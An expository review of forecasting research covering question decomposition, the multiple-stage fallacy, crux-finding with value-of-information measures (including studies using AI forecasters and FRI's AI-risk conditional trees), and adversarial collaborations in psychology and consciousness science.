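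Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues were much less impressed by decomposition in *Judgmental forecasting*, a 2006 review of 25 years of research. They found that researchers had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group who judged the whole. They also found that many proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith", or on its leaving a record that a forecaster can use to defend the result. They repeated a warning by Goodwin and a colleague that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or when answering so many questions tires people.

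### Why this says little about yes-or-no events

These experiments tested Fermi estimates and sums. None had people multiply the probabilities of several steps, as Ana and Ben did, and there are good reasons not to assume that the results carry over to chains of events.

People can guess a quantity wrong by a factor of 100, and most of the benefit of decomposition in the experiments came from preventing errors of that size. Probabilities leave less room for such errors, since a forecaster who says 40% can't be too low by more than a factor of 2.5. The exception is very unlikely events, such as a given American dying of botulism next year, which MacGregor and Armstrong put at 1 in 100 million. Decomposition might well help with such events, but all ten of their questions were about ordinary counts and measurements.

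The conditional probabilities in a chain are also harder to estimate than the factors of a quantity. Someone can estimate the number of cigarettes per smoker without imagining a hypothetical situation. To estimate the chance of construction given financing, Ana has to imagine that investors have already paid for a fusion plant and work out what else would then be true.

The closest test on people is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), which describes two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. The students judged how likely each statement was, first directly and then supposing that some related event was true and supposing that it was false. The researchers combined the answers. The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones on a quadratic score, the family that includes the Brier score, and more consistent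 when the students retook the questionnaire.

This is good evidence for one kind of split, in which the answers are combined as a weighted average. If the related event has a 50% chance, and a student's two conditional answers are each typically off by 10 percentage points in unrelated directions, the average is typically off by only 7. The paper attributes the improvement to this reduction in random error and to the combined answers being less extreme. A chain of probabilities multiplied together makes the answer more extreme, because each further step pushes it closer to zero.

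In *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, niplav makes the same complaint about the mismatch and proposes an experiment. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, sometimes splitting it and sometimes not, and could produce 70 forecasts in under six hours. The fixed time matters because, as one commenter points out, telling people to split a question also makes them think about it for longer, which might explain any improvement. But 70 forecasts are probably too few, since a later experiment on AI systems used 500 questions and even that wasn't quite enough.

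### An experiment with AI forecasters

FutureSearch, which builds AI systems for research and forecasting, ran that experiment in late 2025 and reported it in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had generated 1,499 yes-or-no questions about what would happen by the end of the year, such as whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighters in the country. They picked 500 at random and forecast each one twice.

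For the plain forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the web and wrote up its findings, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used them to give a probability. For the decomposed forecast, an AI agent first wrote three to five sub-questions that it expected to be informative. It had to word each one so that it could be answered without knowing the main question, much as Ought did with its human workers. GPT-5 researched and forecast each sub-question. Gemini 3 Pro then received the sub-questions, GPT-5's research and forecasts on them, and the original research, and gave a probability for the main question.

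The average Brier score was 0.141 without sub-questions and 0.132 with them. To judge whether the difference might be luck, Bosse and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap, redrawing the 500 questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the scores each time. The sub-question version scored better in 94.4% of the redraws. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap heavily (0.122 to 0.161 without sub-questions and 0.115 to 0.149 with them), but the 94.4% is a better guide than the overlap because both versions were tested on the same questions, and a hard set would raise both scores together. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level would require about 97.5%.

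A gain of 0.009 would be useful if it is real. For comparison, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster improved the score by 0.015 on the full set of questions. But it is hard to attribute the gain to splitting the questions. The sub-question version had far more research to draw on, and FutureSearch did the extra research two days after the original research, so some of it may have contained fresher news. A fair control would have done the same amount of extra research, on the same day, on the undivided question.

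FutureSearch gave the sub-answers to Gemini 3 Pro as background instead of multiplying or adding them. It told the model to use them if they helped, but not to anchor on them too much. The experiment therefore tests only the loosest form of decomposition, and gives no evidence on whether multiplying Ana's three numbers produces a better forecast than her gut feeling.

The way the score improved is interesting. Bosse and colleagues break the Brier score into three pieces:

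Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty.

Refinement is what Tetlock calls discrimination, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and is about 0.21 here. With sub-questions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. So Gemini 3 Pro got slightly worse at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, but its probabilities matched how often events happened more closely. The business students may have gained in a similar way, by giving less extreme answers. If better calibration was the only gain, FutureSearch could perhaps have got it with much less work by checking the plain forecasts against past results and adjusting them.

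### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to chains is that they make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

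Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, thinks that three mistakes usually lie behind such results. People estimate the chance of each stage from what they know now, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages went well. They forget that an event may happen by a route that skips a stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so they write 80% or 90% for steps that are nearly certain. The last mistake alone can make a forecast much too low. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, the chance of all ten is 74%, but a forecaster who puts each step at 90% will get 35%.

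A simple model shows how the first mistake works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who survives each stage with a probability of 90%, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who survives each with a probability of 45%. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 49.5%, close to Silver's figure. But each success is evidence that he is strong, so if he survives the first five stages, his chance of surviving the sixth is 80%. His chance of surviving all six is about 6%, roughly four times what Silver's method gives.

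The forecast is still low. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast might not have been crazy in 2015, but he criticizes the 50% given to the later stages. He also says that people who know they should use conditional probabilities still don't adjust enough, because an imagined success surprises them less than a real one would. This is plausible, but the example can't establish it, because Yudkowsky chose it after Trump had started winning. He acknowledges that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance. A fair test would need many chains of conditional forecasts, written down beforehand and scored afterwards.

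Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, which he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Several readers objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown where the mistakes were, and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One reader did offer a specific criticism, that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance of the freezing and storage going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also shrink nearly all the later obstacles. Kaufman would have had to reconsider around 30 probabilities on that assumption.

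Readers also disliked the name. The chain rule is a theorem, so a product of correct conditional probabilities is correct however many stages there are. Calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. One reader passed on a comment from someone who had forecast for Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, who said that the project's top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, is more careful and calls the fallacy "purported".

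People are also said to make the opposite mistake, overestimating the chance that several independent events will all happen. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's argument might explain why. If real obstacles are seldom independent, someone who has got past five of them usually has a better chance at the sixth, so it would often be sensible not to multiply all the probabilities together. This habit would fail only when the obstacles really are independent. For example, a burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks has a 35% chance of opening them all.

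The dispute matters most for estimates that nobody can check against an outcome. For example, Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of a list of premises. Someone who thinks the multiple-stage fallacy made his figure too low should be able to say which later premise he judged without assuming the earlier ones were true, or describe a catastrophe that could happen even if one of the premises were false. The number of premises doesn't by itself count against the estimate, but it does make the result sensitive to small errors repeated across them. If someone assigns 70% to each of six premises when 80% would be right, the product is 12% instead of 26%.

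### When splitting makes an event look more likely

If a forecaster splits an event into the different ways it could happen, the bias should run the other way, toward overestimates. Suppose a disaster could happen by ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 0.5% chance, so the true total is 5%. A forecaster who feels that estimates shouldn't go much below 2% will give each route 2% and get a total of 20%.

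The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain a more general version of this in their support theory. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a description gets its probability from the support it brings to mind. In their formula, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. When someone unpacks A into specific routes, the routes together usually get at least as much support as A did alone, since the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. If A has a support of 3 and B has 7, people will give A 30%. If the two routes to A get 2 each when listed separately, A rises to 4 out of 11, or 36%, although nobody has learned anything new.

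Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had earlier found something similar with fault trees, diagrams engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left out major branches, people moved too little of the missing probability to the branch for "all other problems". When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the pair more probability than the single branch. The first result favours splitting, because people who see only a short list neglect what isn't on it. The second suggests that the answer can depend on how finely someone divides the tree.

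The two biases may be the same. Six stages that must all go right are also six ways to fail, and Silver titled his list "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Support theory predicts that people who read such a list will think failure more likely, and therefore success less likely, which is what Yudkowsky complains about. If so, people overrate whichever outcome someone has described in detail, and neither multiplying nor adding probabilities is biased in itself.

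A forecaster can check for this by breaking down both outcomes. Ben could list the ways a fusion plant might reach the grid by 2040, and separately list the obstacles that might be the first to stop one. If the probabilities he assigns add up to 25% for the routes to success and 90% for the obstacles, his total is 115%, and the extra 15 points come from the way he laid out the question.

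## Cruxes and how to measure them

A forecaster who splits a question can end up with dozens of sub-questions but have time to research only two or three. The best ones to research are the cruxes, the sub-questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question. A double crux is a crux for both sides of a disagreement, and the two sides expect different answers to it. The Center for Applied Rationality taught double crux as part of its curriculum on reasoning techniques, and Duncan Sabien wrote it up in 2017 as a strategy for mutual understanding.

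An important consideration needn't be a crux. Ana and Ben both know that magnets have improved, and both would be much more pessimistic about fusion if magnets hadn't. But they have already taken this into account, so they have nothing left to learn from it.

A point of disagreement needn't be a crux either. Ana and Ben could disagree about whether the first fusion plant will be in America or China, but the answer wouldn't change either's forecast that some plant will supply a grid by 2040. Some questions are cruxes for only one person. Perhaps Ben would become much more optimistic if a government promised to cover cost overruns, while Ana's forecast wouldn't change because she expects private investors to pay for them anyway.

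These are differences of degree, since almost any news about fusion would move Ana's forecast a little. Ranking cruxes requires measuring how much each would move her forecast.

### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does this with a measure called the value of information, or VOI. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, ask a forecaster for the probability of the main event U, the probability of the crux c, and the probability of U if c happens. Suppose the answers are 25%, 20% and 6.2%. The forecaster's probability if c doesn't happen must then be 29.7%, because the two possible forecasts have to average out to the present one:

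0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

FRI measures the size of each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a new probability x and an old probability y,

KL(x, y) = x log₂(x / y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x) / (1 − y)).

If x is right, this is how much a forecaster can expect to gain on the logarithmic score by saying x instead of y. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers:

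VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U)).

In the example, a "yes" is worth 0.178 bits and a "no" is worth 0.008 bits. The VOI is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or 0.042 bits. Learning the answer would also reduce the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.179.

A gain of 0.042 bits is hard to interpret alone, so FRI divides it by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of finding out whether U itself will happen. For a 25% forecast that maximum is 0.811 bits, so this crux provides 5.2% of it. Dividing by the maximum also lets FRI compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 0.25% chance can gain at most 0.025 bits, while someone who gives it a 17% chance can gain up to 0.66 bits.

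VOI accounts for how likely each answer is. A crux that would multiply a forecast by 20 may still have a low VOI if the forecaster thinks it almost certainly won't happen. The current forecast also limits how likely a large increase can be. McCaslin and colleagues point out that someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance can't coherently expect more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that would raise their forecast to 0.1%.

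### Why opponents need to expect different answers

A question can be informative for both sides of a disagreement without bringing them closer together. If both sides assign the same probability to a crux, they can't expect its answer to narrow the gap between them.

To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben both give the crux a probability of q. Let a₁ and a₀ be Ana's forecasts for the main question if the answer is "yes" or "no", and let b₁ and b₀ be Ben's. Each person's present forecast is the average of their two possible forecasts, weighted by q and 1 − q. So the present gap is

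|q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀)|.

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts. The present gap is therefore at most

q|a₁ − b₁| + (1 − q)|a₀ − b₀|,

which is the gap they should expect once they know the answer. One answer may bring them closer, but only if the other would drive them at least as far apart, after allowing for how likely each is.

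Here are two questions that Ana and Ben might ask about fusion, with their forecasts rounded to 40% and 5%. (The numbers are again made up.)

| | Will construction of a plant start by 2032? | Will the government pass a large subsidy by 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability of "yes" | 80% | 50% |
| Ben's probability of "yes" | 10% | 50% |
| Ana's fusion forecast if yes / no | 50% / 0% | 60% / 20% |
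| Ben's fusion forecast if yes / no | 50% / 0% | 8% / 2% |
| VOI for Ana, share of maximum | 18% | 13% |
| VOI for Ben, share of maximum | 65% | 5% |
| Expected gap after the answer | 0 points | 35 points |
| Value of discrimination, share of present disagreement | 100% | −9% |

The first question is a pure double crux. Ana and Ben agree about what each answer would imply and differ only about which to expect. Either answer will close their 35-point gap completely. The subsidy is also a crux for both of them, but their gap would be 52 points if it passes and 18 if it doesn't, for an average of 35.

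The last row shows FRI's measure of the same thing, the value of discrimination or VOD. FRI measures disagreement by how much Ana would gain from adopting Ben's forecast if Ben were right, together with how much Ben would gain from adopting hers if she were right:

D(a, b) = KL(b, a) + KL(a, b).

VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer:

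VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)].

The weight w is a compromise between Ana's and Ben's probabilities for the crux. FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and Ben's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the geometric mean is √(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, or a probability of 40%. The value of w makes no difference for a pure double crux, because they would agree under either answer.

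FRI's measure therefore gives the first question the highest possible score and the second a negative one. The negative score means that Ana and Ben should expect to disagree slightly more once they know about the subsidy. KL is jointly convex, so VOD can never be positive when both sides give the crux the same probability.

The subsidy question is still useful to someone who wants accuracy, because knowing the answer should improve both forecasts. It isn't enough either for Ana and Ben to expect different answers, as their argument about America and China shows.

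A crux with a high VOD can also be useless in practice. The main question is always a perfect double crux for itself, since Ana and Ben will agree on the fusion-by-2040 question once 2040 has passed. They need a crux that resolves much sooner.

### FRI's conditional trees

From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI looked for cruxes about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, for about an hour each.

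Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that could happen by about 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best event or combination of events and gave their probability of extinction if it happened. Assuming it had happened, they repeated the exercise for a later date, such as 2050, and usually for a third. The result is a conditional tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network in which each event changes the chances of later ones. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

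Experts' ideas were usually too vague to forecast, so a separate team turned them into 75 precise questions. One question was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. The team adjusted thresholds like these to avoid questions whose answers were almost certain.

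Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI used their quick answers, along with guesses from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist, then asked the same superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts had less time, so they answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 17%.

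For comparison, seven or eight of the superforecasters also rated ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the results:

| Question | Origin | Average VOI, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
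| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment, by mid-2027 | Platform | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test, before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own, by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A question about language models playing chess | Platform | 0.00% |

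Nine of the 13 interview questions that FRI scored in this way scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The way the questions were selected biases the comparison towards the interviews. FRI chose most of the 13 interview questions because they did well in a first round that included some of the same superforecasters, while it chose the platform questions for their popularity. The two questions that FRI shortlisted at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than several of the platform questions. So the study is some evidence that interviewing experts and then filtering their ideas produces informative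 questions, but it doesn't show that the average idea from an interview is better than a popular question. McCaslin and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms aren't trying to find questions with a high VOI.

A single answer can also change the averages a lot. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% for the second question in the table. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a VOI of 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without this one answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions would be about a third lower but still well above the average for the platform questions. But the ranking of individual questions means little, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

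A deeper problem is that VOI depends on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been news during those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios. If forecasters can change their estimates this much without any of the cruxes being resolved, they may not be good at predicting how they'd update when one is. FRI suggests checking those predictions as the questions resolve from 2030. It has put some of the questions on forecasting platforms, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a series of ten questions that anyone can forecast.

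It can be unclear even whether an event should raise or lower a forecast. The experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected that such a warning might make extinction less likely by leading governments to take the risk seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this particular kind of warning to provoke a useful response. In a separate project, it had asked about warnings that involved many deaths or a lot of damage, and the people most worried about AI expected to be less worried after such warnings.

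When people disagree about which way a piece of evidence should move a probability, their estimates can diverge once they see it. Suppose two people both give extinction a 20% chance and both think a warning is 50% likely. One would go to 30% after a warning and 10% without one, and the other would do the reverse. They will end up 20 points apart whether or not there is a warning.

The experts' most informative questions were also the slowest to resolve. Those for 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum VOI for them, compared with 5.9% for those resolving later. Their top question was whether the world would still have no safe and highly capable AI system by 2070. (FRI's search for cruxes between people who worry about AI risk and people who don't belongs to its work on adversarial collaboration, which the next section covers.)

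### Whether AI models can name their own cruxes

Interviewing more than 20 experts and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues suggested language models might reduce. The easiest way would be to ask a model for the cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can identify in advance which questions its own forecasts will depend on.

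A language model can give a different forecast, for different reasons, each time it answers the same question. Reber and colleagues define a crux as a sub-question on which these forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano forecast 59 games in the American college basketball tournament nine times each. A model had already written three scouting reports on every team, and each forecast used one report per team, so web searches could not cause the forecasts to differ.

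Before seeing any forecasts for a game, the same model read all the reports and listed the factual questions on which it expected analysts to disagree. Reber and colleagues then had it compare every pair of finished forecasts and list the factual questions on which the two disagreed. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the first list included whether free throws would be decisive, and the second included whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

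To compare the lists, they took up to 25 questions from each, mixed them, and grouped those that asked about the same thing. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists. When they kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from, the average was 39.2%. The real overlap was lower than the shuffled overlap in 55 of the 59 games.

Reber and colleagues correctly say the models "do worse than a random shuffle", but the phrase is easy to misread. The shuffle shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source. It doesn't represent a model that guesses at random, since random questions about basketball would rarely match anything on the second list. The result shows that the model's predictions and its actual points of disagreement are different kinds of question, not that the predictions are worse than guesses.

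The predicted cruxes were vaguer, which explains part of the difference. Asking for more specific ones narrowed the shortfall by about a third, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The actual overlap stayed at about 17%. The overlap was also below the shuffled figure for three other model families. On 15 Metaculus questions, where each forecast was based on its own web research, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. The model that predicted the cruxes hadn't seen any of this research, so it had less chance of getting them right.

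Looking for cruxes in one finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance. In the basketball games, cruxes from a single forecast overlapped 18.8% with those from comparing many forecasts, compared with 25.1% after shuffling. On the Metaculus questions, they did about as well as the shuffle. Reading a single forecast still misses many cruxes because it doesn't show which of its assumptions would differ in another forecast.

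Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so they can't tell whether the model missed the ones that mattered. It may have correctly predicted the two questions that would move its forecast most and missed 20 that would hardly move it. They say nobody has yet tested whether the shortfall would remain if each crux were weighted by its value of information.

### Cruxes that move a market

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) used changes in market prices, instead of people's predictions about themselves, to measure the value of cruxes proposed by AI models. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, they gave eight AI models the same set of up to ten news articles and asked each for one yes-or-no crux that would resolve within a particular window of up to 30 days. Another AI model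 then searched the news to find out how and when each crux had resolved.

The score for a crux is the KL divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before it resolved and the average price in the 24 hours after. Dai and colleagues can't calculate the VOI of any single crux, because they never see what the price would have been if the crux had resolved the other way. But averaging the scores over many cruxes gives an estimate of their average VOI, provided each price change reflects the crux and prices don't drift predictably up or down.

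Measuring the fall in uncertainty instead of the KL divergence would give the same average, but the two can differ a lot in a single case. If a scandal takes a candidate from a 90% chance of winning to 50%, people have become more uncertain, so the fall in uncertainty is −0.53 bits. The KL divergence is 0.74 bits, which better reflects how much people have learned.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.016 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.014 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.013. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, came last with 0.009. Markets move constantly, so even a randomly chosen moment in the window scored 0.007 on average. Only the top three models did significantly better than that, and the tests did not correct for comparing eight models. The best moment in each window, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits, but no forecaster could have identified all of those moments in advance.

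The scores depend heavily on wording. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. When they arrested two, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and the crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, and that crux scored 0.002 bits.

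This example also shows how the method can give a crux too little credit. About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. If traders gradually come to think the event is less likely over a month, the price will already reflect most of what they learned by the last day, and the crux will get little credit for it. The method can also give a crux too much credit when other news moves the price on the same day.

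Dai and colleagues therefore checked whether knowing the answers to the cruxes improved forecasts. They gave three other AI models the answers and asked for new forecasts on the main questions. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only a little, although they had moved the market almost as much as Claude's. Dai and colleagues noticed that many of GPT-5.4's highest-scoring cruxes concerned public announcements rather than concrete actions. Such announcements may move prices without providing much information about the final outcome.

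The improvement of 0.022 is larger than the 0.009 that FutureSearch got from splitting questions, but these models received real answers from the future instead of predicted ones. A forecaster who picks a good crux still has to wait for the answer or predict it.

Neither study shows whether people can name their own cruxes or whether knowing them would help. Reber and colleagues say a human study is needed to find out whether cruxes extracted from a model's forecasts improve a person's forecast, and Dai and colleagues tested their cruxes only on other AI models. Polymarket's traders are mostly strangers responding to all the news at once, so a change in the price also doesn't show whether two particular opponents have moved closer together. A simple test would be to ask people like Ana and Ben where they think they disagree before they split their question, and then check their answers against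 the numbers in their tree.

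## What happens when opponents work together without a judge

Opponents in an adversarial collaboration have to plan their research together, unlike traders on Polymarket, who never have to talk to the people they bet against. Some collaborations have an arbiter, but the arbiter only runs the study and settles disputes about procedure.

### An eight-step protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up a protocol for such projects. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, revised it after trying it on a dispute of their own:

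1. A researcher who wants to attack a rival's paper proposes joint research instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter and collect the data.
2. They agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the study includes a replication.
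4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
5. They agree to publish together. If they still disagree at the end, each side writes its own discussion, and the arbiter enforces the length limit.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
7. Everyone works quickly and to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
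8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that the opponents may be unable to agree on major revisions.

The written predictions stop people from misremembering what they expected. They also force each side to say how much a bad result would count against their view, as Tetlock asks pundits to do. Step 4 allows extra experiments because people who dislike a result tend to notice flaws in the experiment that produced it. This gives them one chance to show that the flaws mattered.

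The three psychologists thought their method was new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had published a similar collaboration in 1988. Latham and Erez had disagreed about the effect of letting people help set their own goals, and Locke had worked with both of them.

### Kahneman against Hertwig

The dispute in 2001 was about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. The mistake still appeared when they asked how many women like Linda fit each description,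 as long as different people judged the two descriptions.

Ralph Hertwig attributed the mistake to the word "and", which can combine two groups. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups. People might likewise read "bank tellers and active feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, and they would then be correct to give a higher number for that phrase than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read that way, and predicted that the mistake would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter.

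The table gives people's average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Each person judged only one of the three.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated categories to judge as well | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

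Kahneman was right in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated category (high school teachers). In the second experiment, the mistake disappeared with "and are" but not with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman replied with five unrelated categories and an instruction to rank them first, and the mistake came back with both wordings. Each man's prediction held in the follow-up he had proposed, but nobody had foreseen the overall pattern. The three experiments also used different groups of students, which may explain some of the differences in results.

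Kahneman wrote afterwards that experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, though experiment 2 had completely surprised him. He suggested that people read a description more carefully when they see it alone, so the mistake should return if an experimenter distracts them. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less than he thought. But he pointed out that the extra categories in experiment 3 had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the "and are" estimate almost unchanged. An experimenter could therefore make the mistake appear or disappear by choosing the right categories.

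Hertwig and Kahneman acknowledged that they had not reached agreement, but they considered the project a success because it had produced a surprise and some new hypotheses to test. Hertwig also conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people can avoid the mistake under some conditions.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Participants made the mistake when judging Linda, and the researchers found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it. Participants did not make it when judging James, a second character from the 2001 experiments, so the mistake seems to depend on the story.

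### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium has since used adversarial collaboration on a much larger scale to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and in humans the network is probably towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part.

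*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results were published. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions and the pass/fail criteria, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. The teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

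| | Integrated information predicts | Global workspace predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what someone sees? | At the back, and the front adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguish faces from objects, but the prefrontal cortex carries little about which way a face points |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back; generally no prefrontal burst at the end |
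| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, throughout | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas | No lasting synchrony within the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

Both theories therefore got something important wrong. The missing burst is hard to blame on poor instruments. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measurement in consciousness research, points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared and other areas responded when it disappeared.

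The consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the global workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had expected something like this. Their experiment tests each theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness happens, so a theorist can change the location and keep the mathematics. Writing predictions down in advance can't prevent this, because a theory always includes more than the predictions derived from it.

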